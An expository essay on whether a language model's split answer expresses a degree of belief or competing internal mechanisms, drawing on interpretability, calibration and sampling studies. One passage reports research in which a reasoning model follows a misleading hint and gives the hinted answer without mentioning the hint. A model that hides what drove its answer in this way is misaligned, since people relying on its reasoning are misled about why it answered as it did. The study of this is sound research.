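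The ratio between those two numbers is less than 2 to 1, while the raw count of examples is 3 to 1. If each example has a 10% chance of being wrong, divided equally between the two other operations, then three examples of addition and one of subtraction favour addition over subtraction by (0.9 ÷ 0.05)², or 324 to 1. So if the split is a degree of belief, it gives far too much weight to the single subtraction example.

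The researchers also measured entropy while Qwen3-4B reasoned in writing before it answered. Its average entropy per token rose from 0.0952 to 0.1161 nats when one example was false (a nat is about 1.44 bits). When they masked five heads that attended heavily to particular examples and were sensitive to errors in them, entropy fell to 0.1148. When they masked five late heads whose support for the right rule dropped most, it fell to 0.1120, reversing about a fifth of the rise.

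The conflict reading predicts that uncertainty will fall when some heads are removed, but the decline seen here is only weak support for it. The standard deviations are around 0.02, several times larger than either reduction. A 60/40 split has an entropy of 0.673 nats, so an average near 0.1 means that the model was almost certain of most tokens. The average doesn't show how the probability was divided at the answer. A committee would also become more certain if a few dissenting members left. The effect on accuracy was clearer. Masking the selected heads raised accuracy by up to a relative 11%, though by less than 2% in Qwen3-4B, while masking random heads lowered it in every model.

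### Two biographies of the same person

The study by Pham and colleagues comes closest to the Marlow example, because both answers come from training and the prompt contains neither. The study used 2,000 fictional people whose names did not appear in a copy of GPT-2's training text, and 1,000 of them had two contradictory biographies. Niels Cavalli, for example, studied economics at the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and finance at the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. The name of every university and employer began with a different token, so the first token was enough to identify the model's answer.

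They continued training four models (GPT-2 XL, Meta's OPT-2.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B) on all 3,000 biographies. They also trained a matched clean copy, which saw the same 2,000 people with only one biography each. The clean copy sees each university slightly less often, so for two of the models they trained another version in which new people received the leftover facts. This hardly changed the patching results.

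Pham and colleagues used the logit lens to follow both copies of GPT-2 XL through its 48 layers. Entropy fell similarly in both copies until layer 40. After that, it continued towards 0 in the clean copy, but in the other copy it rose towards 1 bit, the entropy of an even split between two answers. The other three models showed the same overall pattern. Pham and colleagues conclude that the model forms a prediction early and that the contradiction affects it only in the last layers.

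If so, the balance between the two answers forms too late for most of the network to use it. Any component that used the balance to make the model more cautious about Cavalli's university would have to be in the last eight layers. The balance is therefore less likely to serve as a credence on this prompt, though a different prompt might bring the two records together earlier.

However, the clean copy has learned one answer per person, so it differs from the other copy in certainty as well as in conflict. The late rise in entropy might appear whenever a model is unsure which university to name. One could test this by training a third copy on biographies that say only that Cavalli studied at "one of two universities, Ukopnwm or Ohfgrgr". If its entropy also fell and then rose late, the pattern would be a sign of uncertainty in general.

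### Switching off one answer

Pham and colleagues next tried to change the models' answers. When a model's top answer about a person came from the second biography, they counted how often an intervention changed it to the answer in the first. They also ran the tests on DynamicQA, a set of questions about real subjects. To create contradictions, they replaced the facts in real passages with false alternatives and continued training the models on both versions. These "real-world" conflicts are partly artificial too, but the subjects may have appeared many times in the models' earlier training.

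Depending on the model, patching a whole attention layer from the clean copy changed 21% to 67% of answers about the invented people and 14% to 43% of answers about the real subjects. The most effective layers were always among the last few.

Working with individual heads was more effective. For each answer, the researchers selected the 30 heads that contributed most to its logit, then discarded any that contributed strongly to both answers. Of the remaining heads, they either switched off those behind the current answer or multiplied those behind the other answer by 5.

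| Model | Type of conflict | Average number of single-answer heads | Answers changed by switching off | Answers changed by amplifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Invented | 13.4 | 67% | 98% |
| GPT-2 XL | Real | 10.6 | 41% | 78% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Invented | 7.5 | 84% | 99% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Real | 5.0 | 41% | 73% |
| OPT-2.7B | Invented | 13.9 | 99% | 99.8% |
| OPT-2.7B | Real | 7.1 | 51% | 87% |
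| Qwen3-4B | Invented | 7.3 | 82% | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B | Real | 5.3 | 20% | 56% |

The experiment with invented biographies largely meets the first condition for conflict, that an experimenter can switch off one mechanism and leave the other working. After the ablation, OPT-2.7B nearly always gave the university or employer from the other biography, rather than a different one from the data or nonsense.

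The table shows between a fifth and a half fewer single-answer heads in the real conflicts than in the invented ones, a smaller gap than Pham and colleagues suggest when they call these heads "far more common" in the invented conflicts. The gap was larger when the heads were switched off, which changed 82% of Qwen3-4B's answers in the invented conflicts but only 20% in the real ones. Pham and colleagues attribute this to the many uncontrolled mentions of both answers in the models' original training text. The idea of two separable mechanisms fits best in the most artificial case.

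In Llama-3.2-1B, switching off only the heads that supported one answer but not the other changed 84% of the invented cases. Switching off all 30 heads selected for that answer, including those that supported both, changed only 43%, probably because this also removed support that the other answer needed. So even in the invented conflicts, the two answers share much of their machinery.

These results give less evidence about the second condition, that each mechanism is committed. Pham and colleagues counted how often the top answer changed, and a change could leave the new answer at 51% or 99%. When the split is nearly even, a small effect is enough to change the answer. If a model gives Birch 52% and Alder 48%, the log-odds of Birch over Alder are 0.08, so removing any head that favours Birch by more than that puts Alder ahead. If the mechanism for Alder were committed, removing the heads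 for Birch would raise Alder's probability to nearly 100%.

The researchers picked heads for each question by how much they contributed to one of the two answers. Selecting them this way can make many heads with small effects look like one mechanism that strongly favors that answer. Random heads did worse in a comparison on the real conflicts, but that only confirms that the selected heads mattered. A better check would use the fact that Cavalli's subject changes with his university. If the heads that raise "Ukopnwm" also raise "economics" later in the sentence, that would be an independent reason to treat them as one mechanism that retrieves one biography.

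The experiments also leave out the feed-forward blocks. If those blocks store much of what the model learned about Cavalli, the heads may only move the two answers to the position where the model makes its prediction.

### The search for a shared circuit

Pham and colleagues looked for a single circuit (a group of components that work together on one task) that handles every contradiction. They listed the heads that were among the top contributors in at least half of the 1,000 invented conflicts, and found 5 in GPT-2 XL, 14 in OPT-2.7B, 24 in Qwen3-4B and 27 in Llama-3.2-1B. They then patched these heads from the clean copy.

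In GPT-2 XL, this changed only 5% of the answers about invented people and 3% of those about real subjects. In the other models, it changed 33% to 52% and 14% to 29%, respectively. Pham and colleagues take these results as evidence against a shared circuit that is easy to find. They suggest instead that a separate circuit retrieves each fact and the stronger signal determines the answer, but acknowledge that a finer search could still find shared parts. In Qwen3-4B, using the same 24 heads changed half of the answers, which suggests that the circuits do share some parts.

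The search gives only indirect evidence about the third condition, that nothing resolves the conflict between the mechanisms. It began with heads that contribute directly to one of the two answers, so it would miss a component that contributes to neither and resolves conflicts by weakening other heads. The output gives better evidence, because the entropy would have fallen again in the last layers if a later component had resolved the conflict for Cavalli.

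### When conflict is also a good prediction

For people with two biographies, the four models behaved much as if they had no preference between the two answers. In GPT-2 XL, the average difference between the answers' probabilities was close to zero. Each model's top answer came from the second biography for between 486 and 503 of the 1,000 people. For many individual people, the models must have divided their probability between the two answers. If they had instead been certain of the first answer for half of the people and of the second for the rest, the average difference would still have been close to zero, but the final entropy would have stayed near 0.

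An even split is also the best prediction of the text. Each of these people has two biographies, which give different universities or employers. Training favours probabilities that match such frequencies, so an ideal base model would give each answer 50%. A careful reader of both biographies with no reason to trust one over the other would also have a credence of 0.5 in each answer.

Conflict between mechanisms, accurate text prediction and a reasonable credence therefore all give 50% here. If a researcher proved that Cavalli's 50/50 split comes from two mechanisms, each fully favoring a different answer, that would not show that 50% is a bad estimate or an accident, because training can produce such a balance. The accuracy of the 50% estimate also does not show that anything in the model represents doubt.

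Separating these possibilities requires biographies that differ in how common and how trustworthy they are. Suppose Alder appears in three biographies of Marlow and Birch in one. A model that matched the text would give Alder 75%. If all three Alder biographies came from a source that is usually wrong about other people in the data, a credence that reflected the evidence would be below 75%, perhaps below 50%. The two mechanisms could compete in either case, but their relative strength would show whether training had fitted them to frequency alone or also to reliability. Pham and colleagues gave each version one biography, so their results cannot distinguish the two possibilities.

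### Weak contributions that add up

Models can also reach an answer without any strong mechanism. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) studied how Pythia-2.8B completes true sentences such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They divided each attention head's contribution according to the words it attended to, and found several groups of components that favoured "Italy" in different ways.

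Some heads read "Colosseum" and raised the scores of words associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others read "country" and raised the scores of many country names, almost regardless of the subject. A third kind did both, and the feed-forward blocks also raised the scores of many countries. All the groups raised "Italy", so it had the highest total when the model added their contributions.

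Chughtai and colleagues explain the principle with a network that decides whether a number is divisible by 6, although no single part of it tests for that. One part adds 1 to the score for "true" if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant of 1.5 counts towards "false". The network answers "true" for 12, which scores 2 against 1.5, and "false" for 4, which scores only 1.

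The same arithmetic applies to Marlow. Suppose one part adds 10 to the logits of 25 universities, including Alder, and another adds 10 to those of "Alder", her birthplace and her employer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and every other logit at zero, the first part alone would give "Alder" a probability of 4%, and the second alone would give it 19%. Together they would give it 99.9%.

This complicates the search for committed mechanisms. Testing heads one at a time would reveal none committed to Alder, although a larger group of them clearly is. The part that raises all 25 universities would belong equally to a mechanism for Alder and one for Birch. It may correspond to the heads that Pham and colleagues discarded for supporting both answers, but nobody has checked this.

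It also suggests that a split can arise without a second record. When Chughtai and colleagues prompted the model with "Stephen Hawking is a professor at the university of", it ranked "Cambridge" first and "Edinburgh" second, ahead of "Manchester" and "Oxford". Components that raise the score of every university can bring a wrong one near the top. If the model had only a weak record of Marlow at Alder, Birch could get its 40% just because it is a university with a common name. Switching off the heads that retrieve the Alder record would then leave Birch as one candidate among many, whereas in a true conflict between two records Birch would get almost all the probability.

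Chughtai and colleagues used 106 prompts about facts that the model mostly knew, and they did not measure how important each group of components was. They showed that weak contributions can add up to a confident answer, but not how often they produce a divided one. Pham and colleagues found clear conflicts, but the clearest came from fictional people whose two biographies differ by design. When the model's answer is split about a real person with a few scattered and partly inconsistent mentions in the training text, a rival record could easily supply some of the support for Birch and general-purpose components the rest.

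## What calibration shows about a split answer

Experiments inside a model can show how a 60/40 split arises, but not whether 60% is a good estimate. To check that, researchers have to collect many questions on which the model assigns about 60% to its top answer and count how often that answer is right.

### How researchers measure calibration

A model is calibrated on a set of questions if, for every probability p:

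P(the answer is correct | the model gives it probability p) = p

In a calibrated model, 60% of the answers given a probability of 60% are correct, as are 90% of those given 90%. Most studies check only the top answer to each question. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, point out that this leaves the smaller probabilities untested. Suppose a model splits 60/40 between two answers on each of 100 questions, and its first choice is right on 60 of them. Its second choice might be right on the other 40, or on only 10, with some other answer correct on the remaining 30. The model passes the check in both cases, so a good result supports the 60% on "Alder" but not the 40% on "Birch".

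A reliability diagram displays the result. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by probability, then plots each bin's average probability along the bottom and its share of correct answers up the side. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 60% to each of 100 answers, of which 60 are right, and 90% to each of 200 answers, of which 150 are right. The first bin is on the diagonal and the second is 15 percentage points below it. The expected calibration error, a common summary, is the average distance of the bins from the diagonal, weighted by each bin's share of the answers. Here it is ⅓ × 0 + ⅔ × 0.15 = 0.10.

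### Why training on text favours calibration

Pretraining minimises log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a share f of the relevant texts continue with "Alder" and the rest with "Birch", and the model gives them p and 1 − p. The average loss is L(p) = −f ln p − (1 − f) ln(1 − p), and its slope is:

dL/dp = −f/p + (1 − f)/(1 − p) = (p − f) ÷ (p(1 − p))

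The slope is negative when p is below f and positive when p is above it, so the loss is lowest at p = f. If f is 0.6, the average loss is 0.673 at p = 0.6, 0.696 at p = 0.7 and 0.984 at p = 0.9. The same algebra applies to a set of questions, where f is the share of questions whose top answer is right.

Early evidence came from multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is one letter. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large models were well calibrated on such questions when the format was suitable. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) showed good calibration in the base model and worse calibration after post-training.

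### From tokens to meanings

Open questions are harder, because a model can give the same answer in many wordings. "Alder", "She went to Alder" and "It was the University of Alder" all name the same university. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample many answers to each question and group them by meaning. They measure the model's confidence as the share of samples in the largest group, and count the model as right if that group's answer is right. If confidence matches accuracy across a set of questions, the model is semantically calibrated on that set.

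Pretraining does not directly train models to be calibrated in this way, so Nakkiran and colleagues offer a theory of why it might happen anyway. The first part is a theorem about rules that adjust the probability of the top answer according to how confident the model is in it, such as "whenever the top answer has 70%, lower it to 60%". Such a rule multiplies the probability of every wording of that answer by the same factor, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. The theorem states that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no such rule would reduce its log loss on those questions.

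For example, if the model gives 70% to answers that are right 60% of the time, the rule above cuts its average loss from 0.696 to 0.673. The general proof uses the slope of the log loss with respect to a logit. With softmax, this slope is the token's probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the token came next and 0 if it did not. When the probabilities match the outcomes on average, the slopes average to zero and no adjustment of this kind reduces the loss.

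The second part is Nakkiran and colleagues' assumption that a well-trained base model has already made every improvement it could easily learn. An earlier theorem by Błasiok and colleagues partly supports this assumption, but nobody has proved it for real language models.

It remains to say when the improvement is easy. A model writes one token at a time, so it has to spread a change to the final answer over its choices of words. Nakkiran and colleagues derive the adjustment that each token needs:

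new probability ∝ old probability × (1 + (k − 1) × g)

Here k is the factor applied to the top answer, and g is the chance that the model will give that answer if it writes this token next. Suppose the model begins half of its answers about Marlow with "She", which leads to Alder 80% of the time, and half with "At", which leads to Alder 40% of the time. Overall, 60% of its answers name Alder. To lower that to 50%, k must be ⅔. The formula then lowers "She" from 50% to about 46% and raises "At" to about 54%. The rest of the change comes from later tokens in the sentence.

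The network needs the 80% and the 40% before it has written anything in order to make the first adjustment. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could calculate the new probabilities from such numbers, but not that training would produce that circuit. Their overall claim is therefore a conjecture that a base model will be semantically calibrated if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will divide, which doesn't require identifying the correct answer.

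### Testing the theory

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of math problems (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). For each question they drew 50 answers at temperature 1. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for math only, after step-by-step reasoning.

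Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly all cases. Models with a billion parameters or fewer did about as well as large ones, and phrasing made little difference.

Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually overconfident. The theory does not predict that they will be calibrated, because training on rewards or preferences does not minimise log loss. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and a version trained further on example responses were better calibrated than a version also trained on preferences. This fits the theory, since training on examples uses log loss.

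Step-by-step reasoning also broke calibration on mathematics, but it made base models underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common final answer was almost always right, even when it appeared in only a modest share of the 50 samples. A 60/40 split between final answers would therefore greatly understate the leading answer's reliability. According to the theory, this happens because the model cannot predict its final answer before it starts reasoning. The same base models were calibrated on the same problems when they answered without reasoning first.

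To test this explanation, the researchers trained small adapters on five Qwen2.5 base models to produce each model's own eventual answers directly from a GSM8K question. Where an adapter succeeded, the model tended to be well calibrated. However, this comparison has only 15 points, all from one model family and one dataset. Most of the failures involved step-by-step reasoning, so some other effect of reasoning could explain the pattern.

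### Two later studies that seem to disagree

In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) extended the work to long scientific answers, using 685,000 responses from up to 20 models. They found that agreement between repeated answers stayed well calibrated in post-trained and reasoning models, though the theory might suggest otherwise.

In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found large calibration errors. They drew 50 answers per question from five commercial models of early 2026. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average confidence of 83.5% but answered 48.2% of the questions correctly. Across all five models and three datasets, the expected calibration error ranged from 0.17 to 0.67.

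The two results conflict less than they appear to. Müller and colleagues judged calibration largely from diagrams and from the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins. A model that is right 40%, 60% and 80% of the time when its confidence is 60%, 80% and 100% has a perfect correlation but is overconfident in every bin. Their multiple-choice tests also asked about each option separately, so a model that rejected all four options would be right three times out of four. Wang and colleagues measured the gap between confidence and accuracy on open questions, which is closer to the Marlow case.

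The difficulty of the questions does not by itself explain the models' apparent overconfidence. People chose the SimpleQA questions partly because earlier models failed them, but base models were still calibrated on SimpleQA in the Apple experiments. The counting method also explains little of it. Choosing the most common of 50 answers and using its share of the same 50 as the confidence tends to overstate confidence, because an answer can come out on top partly by chance. But when Wang and colleagues chose the answer from one half of the samples and measured its share in the other half, the calibration error fell by only 0.006 to 0.020.

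### Does calibration require information about the model's own answers?

If the theory is right, a calibrated base model has information about its likely answers before it writes them, and uses that information to choose its words. A state that guides word choice in this way is more like a credence than a next-token probability alone is. The 60% would also affect more than the choice of a single word.

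But the argument applies only when the opening words depend on the answer. In the example above, "She" led to Alder more often than "At" did. If every opening led to Alder equally often, g would be the same for all of them, and the formula would not change the first word's probabilities. The model could then make the whole correction at the word that names the university, where the logits already contain the necessary information. A model could therefore be calibrated about Marlow even if the balance between Alder and Birch formed only in the last few layers, as it did in GPT-2 XL for people with two biographies.

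The model also has to predict its own behaviour. A manager who knows how the two clerks' coin is weighted can predict that 60% of callers will hear "Alder" without having any opinion about where Marlow studied. If the model is calibrated, such predictions also match the truth across many questions, but pretraining can produce that match by balancing mechanisms that are each committed to one answer.

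A degree of belief should also stay consistent when the form of the question changes, and good calibration on one form doesn't guarantee this. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) gave models 160 short passages, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. They asked whether each label applied and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities of "yes" should add up to 1, but for Qwen3.8-27B the sum was off by 0.293 on average. In 196 of 480 pairs, the model's first-token probabilities favored "no" for both the statement and its negation. For Jev, a commercial model whose developer describes it as trained for calibrated decisions, the sum was off by only 0.064, but its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1.

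### A calibrated 60% that is wrong in each half

Calibration is a property of a set of questions, so errors in one part of the set can cancel errors in another. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions about where people studied, and on each one it gives its top answer a probability of 60% and its second answer 40%. One mechanism recalls facts about the person, and another favours universities with common names. Recall supports the top answer on half of the questions and the second answer on the other half, and the university with the common name is the remaining answer each time.

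| Mechanism behind the top answer | Questions | Model's probability | Top answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 50 | 60% | 40 (80%) |
| Common name | 50 | 60% | 20 (40%) |
| Both halves together | 100 | 60% | 60 (60%) |

The model's 60% confidence in its first answer matches that answer's accuracy over all 100 questions, so the point lies exactly on the diagonal of a reliability diagram. But 60% is too low for the first half, where the first answer is right on 40 of 50 questions, and too high for the second half, where it is right on 20 of 50. If the second answer is right on the other 30 questions in the second half, the model should have preferred it there, which would have raised its total from 60 correct answers to 70.

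Perez-Lebel and colleagues measure this kind of error with grouping loss, which is how much the true rates vary among cases with the same score. In their example, a test gives a group of patients a 60% risk of cancer, but everyone in one subgroup has cancer and only 20% of the other subgroup do. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) describes a model that is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals, but perfectly calibrated over the two together.

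Splitting the questions into groups with different accuracy shows that the 60% is a mistake only if the split uses information that the model has. Someone who could not tell the two halves apart would be right to use 60% for every question. And if the questions were sorted by whether the top answer was correct, the rates would be 100% and 0%, which would make any estimate in between look wrong. In this example the model does have the information, because the halves differ in which of its own mechanisms supports the top answer.

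The model could also cut its average log loss from 0.673 to 0.587 by giving those same answers 80% in one half and 40% in the other. Nakkiran and colleagues extend their theory to such cases, arguing that a base model should be calibrated within each of two groups if it can easily predict its own answers and easily tell the groups apart. They have in mind groups defined by dataset, such as trivia and mathematics, but the reasoning applies equally to groups defined by internal activity. If later layers can easily detect which mechanism produced an answer, pretraining should have removed most of the miscalibration within each group.

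### Calibration within groups defined by internal activity

This suggests an experiment in which a researcher gathers questions where the model gives its top answer a probability close to 60%, then sorts them by what happens inside the network. One group might contain splits between two strong opposing mechanisms, like the earlier contributions of +3.0 and −2.595, and the other splits from weak contributions, such as +0.2 and +0.205. The researcher would then compare how often the top answer is right in each group.

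She should fix the sorting rule on one set of questions and measure accuracy on another, because a flexible enough rule can find groups that differ by chance. She should also keep the range of probabilities narrow, since a bin from 50% to 70% would mix answers that ought to differ in accuracy. For a gap between 55% and 65% accuracy to be twice its standard error, she would need about 190 questions in each group. A gap between 40% and 80% would require far fewer.

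If both groups were correct about 60% of the time, a 60% output would indicate the same accuracy however it arose. That would support the credence reading, though it would not rule out conflict between well-balanced mechanisms. If the groups' accuracy differed widely, the 60% could hardly be the model's best estimate, because the output would leave out relevant information that the network contains. A gap would show that the output is a poor measure of any credence the model has, but it would not prove that the model has none, since people also fail to use what they know.

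Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*. They asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and measured its confidence by how well its repeated answers agreed. The calibration curve for the whole group lay near the diagonal. When they separated the people by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and the French but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

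They also used an algorithm to sort the questions into groups based on numbers from the model's top layer. Across three kinds of question and two models, the grouping loss for answer agreement was between 0.0003 and 0.047. The 80%/40% example would score 0.08 on the same scale, which adds the squared errors for "right" and "wrong". The measured effects were therefore smaller than in the invented example, but they are lower bounds because the algorithm may have missed better ways to sort the questions. The top layer's numbers also reflect the subject of the question, so the groups may not correspond to different mechanisms behind the answer.

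### Could a model be calibrated by imitation?

A sceptic can accept that base models are calibrated but attribute this to copying. If the proportion of people giving an answer in the training text roughly matched the chance that it was correct, a model that reproduced those proportions would be calibrated without having any doubt of its own.

The results for small models count against the simplest version of this objection. When a model is calibrated, its average confidence equals its average accuracy. A small model gets fewer trivia questions right than a large one, so if both are calibrated, the small one must be less confident on average. But the people who wrote the training text were equally sure of the answers whichever model is trained on it. So part of the small model's spread must come from what it has failed to learn, not from disagreement in the text. The objection fits better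 where the text is divided, as with Marlow's two universities.

Log loss rewards a model for matching the text, whether or not the text is right. Nakkiran and colleagues accept this limit. They would not expect a model to be calibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, because the correct answers differ from what people often write. If a model gave an answer 60% on such a question, that number would still depend on what the model had learned, but it would be an estimate of how likely a text is to give that answer.

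Ordinary trivia can't distinguish between the two interpretations, because the usual answer is nearly always the true one. Using biographies that differ in how common and how trustworthy they are, as suggested for the experiment by Pham and colleagues, could distinguish between them.

### What a split means after post-training

Most people use post-trained models, whose probabilities are much less reliable than those of base models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares six base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The average calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.22. Most of the increase came from post-training, and the chat format added a little.

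In the simplest case, post-training sharpens the probabilities evenly, much as a lower temperature does. If it tripled every log-odds, a base model's 60/40 split would become 77/23, and a 60/40 split in the post-trained model would correspond to 53/47 in the base model. The post-trained probabilities would be wrong but still informative, since dividing their log-odds by three would correct them.

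Müller and colleagues found that many post-trained models put nearly all their probability on one option whether or not it was right, which leaves little information for rescaling to recover. Mistral's models were an exception. Among reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral showed the same collapse, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept their probabilities spread out. A summary calibration score can hide a collapse, because a model that gave every answer a probability of 60% would have no calibration error if it were right 60% of the time.

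Even when the output is overconfident, the network may retain better information. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, trained a simple linear map that turns a post-trained model's final internal state into an estimate of the state the base model would have had. They passed the result through the base model's output layer and used the average probability of the tokens in the answer as its confidence. On TriviaQA, this removed most of the calibration error:

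| Post-trained model | Error from its own probabilities | Error after the linear map | Error from the base model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.173 | 0.039 | 0.031 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.341 | 0.139 | 0.112 |
| Olmo2-7B | 0.212 | 0.031 | 0.027 |

The map did less well on harder questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama's error fell only from 0.453 to 0.249. As with probes, success shows that the information can be extracted, but not that the post-trained model uses it. The result is still encouraging for the credence reading, because the network may still represent uncertainty that its lopsided output doesn't show.

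Tan and colleagues also found that every stage of Olmo2's post-training harmed calibration, whereas training Mistral-7B on example responses did little harm in the Apple experiments. The results may differ because the studies used different measures. An average over tokens includes the model's confidence in its phrasing, which training on a uniform style would raise even if the model remained equally uncertain about its answers. Grouping samples by meaning removes most of that effect.

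Post-training doesn't have to harm calibration, because developers choose what to reward. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), rewards for correctness alone produced the most overconfident models, while rewards based on the Brier score produced well-calibrated ones. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a reward that depends on how the sampled answers split. The reward for a correct answer increases as more of the other samples agree with it, and the reward for a wrong answer decreases.

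Used alone, that reward can discourage correct answers. Suppose one sample out of ten correctly says "Alder" and the other nine say "Birch". The correct answer agrees with none of the others and gets the lowest reward, while each wrong answer gets slightly more because one sample disagrees with it. The method therefore adds a separate reward for being correct. If such training succeeds, a 60% probability on "Alder" may be a good guide to accuracy simply because developers trained the model's probabilities to match its accuracy. Calibration is then weaker evidence about the internal state behind that probability.

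## What repeated sampling shows about a split answer

When a model gives a one-token answer at temperature 1, each answer is a random draw from its output distribution. Asking the same question many times and counting the answers therefore only estimates probabilities that were already in the output. If 60 of 100 answers to the Marlow prompt are "Alder", the estimated probability of "Alder" is 60%, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. With 10,000 draws, the standard error would be about half a point. Researchers often treat this estimate as the model's confidence, but no number of draws can show whether the 60% comes from a degree of belief or from a conflict, since both can produce the same distribution.

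### Answer frequency as a measure of credence

Keeling and Street object to reading a credence from answer frequencies, partly because the frequencies depend on the temperature and on how the system trims the list of candidate tokens. A credence should instead be encoded in the model's weights. They think researchers can avoid both distortions by using the training temperature and setting p to 1 in top-p sampling, which keeps every token available.

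The third objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody has explained why a credence of 0.6 that the answer is Alder should make a model say "Alder" 60% of the time. A person with that credence, asked 100 times, would probably say "Alder, I think" every time. Pretraining doesn't explain it either, because it trains a base model to predict text rather than to report beliefs.

Counting sampled answers is more useful when the same answer can be worded in many ways. Keeling and Street cite a 2023 method by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, now known as semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. Suppose a model words "Alder" in three ways, with 20% probability each, and "Birch" in one way, with 40%. The entropy is 1.33 nats over wordings but 0.67 over universities. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*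 (2026) also groups continuations by meaning, but calculates their probabilities from the token probabilities and adds a category for text that gives none of the listed answers. Semantic calibration also relies on this kind of grouping. Grouping removes differences in wording, but a clerk in doubt and two certain clerks with a coin would still have the same semantic entropy.

### What happens after a word is drawn

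Researchers learn more from sampling when they stop a model partway through a response, change one token and let it continue. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. The model first wrote one response to each question. At every token in that response, the researchers listed the alternatives with a probability of at least 5%, substituted each in turn and had the model finish the response 30 times. They then weighted the final answers by the probabilities of the paths that led to them, which gave a distribution over answers at every point in the text.

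In some responses, one token changed this distribution abruptly. Across tasks of 30 questions each, the share of questions with such a shift ranged from 0% for simple coin-flip puzzles to 63% for joining the last letters of four names. One question depended on identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct actress, Robin Tunney, was the most probable answer until the model wrote "Mia". Then nearly all the probability moved to Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. Measured confidence was about 40% at the first token and about 100% at the last.

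A collapse like this is sensible for predicting text, because a document that says Marlow studied at Alder will rarely say she studied at Birch a few lines later. But a belief about Marlow should not change this way, because a random draw of "Alder" provides no evidence about where she studied. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in Alder who had to write down one name would still have that credence afterwards. If the model gives "Alder" 99% when it next names her university, that probability is not a credence of 0.6. Even so, the model might repeat "Alder" for consistency, as a person might, while its internal state still carries information about the alternative.

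Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, looked for such information in Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as it worked through 10 maths problems. They trained a probe to predict, from the model's internal numbers at each token, how its final answers would divide if it were sampled repeatedly from that point. They trained a second probe to make the same prediction from the internal numbers of another model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, as it read the same text. The error was 0.11 for the Llama probe and 0.19 for the Gemma probe. Always predicting the most common answer gave an error of 0.85.

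This suggests that Llama's internal state holds information about its alternatives that isn't in the text. But the sample is tiny, and the researchers tested the probes on other tokens from the same texts, where neighbouring tokens are likely to have similar distributions. Gemma is also the smaller model, which could explain part of the gap. Even if the internal state does hold information about future answers, that information isn't necessarily an opinion about the facts.

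Zur and colleagues also used activation steering to push the model towards a chosen answer. In one problem, this often worked until the model wrote the word "loss", which made its answer almost certain, and hardly ever worked after that. Steering generally worked better where the chosen answer was still more probable (a correlation of 0.57), so they propose using steering success to measure uncertainty. But adding a fixed amount to the answer's logit could produce the same pattern in a network that does not represent uncertainty. For example, adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but 1% to only 7%.

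### Gradual changes and a model's own words

An answer can also shift gradually. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was (B). They found 40 questions where the hint raised the frequency of the wrong answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each, they chose one response that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first sentence of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint and had the model complete the response 100 times. They then repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on.

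The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. Each sentence seems to have added a slight bias, much as each member of the committee adds a little evidence. But we can't infer from this how the bias arose inside the network, because a single mechanism that strongly favored (B) could also have influenced the reasoning a little at a time.

*Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) restarts a model from intermediate points in its reasoning and takes the most common of the resulting answers. This improved accuracy by up to 13% on a set of 2024 competition problems. The spread of answers also differed between correct and incorrect solutions, so further sampling can provide information about reliability that a single final answer leaves out.

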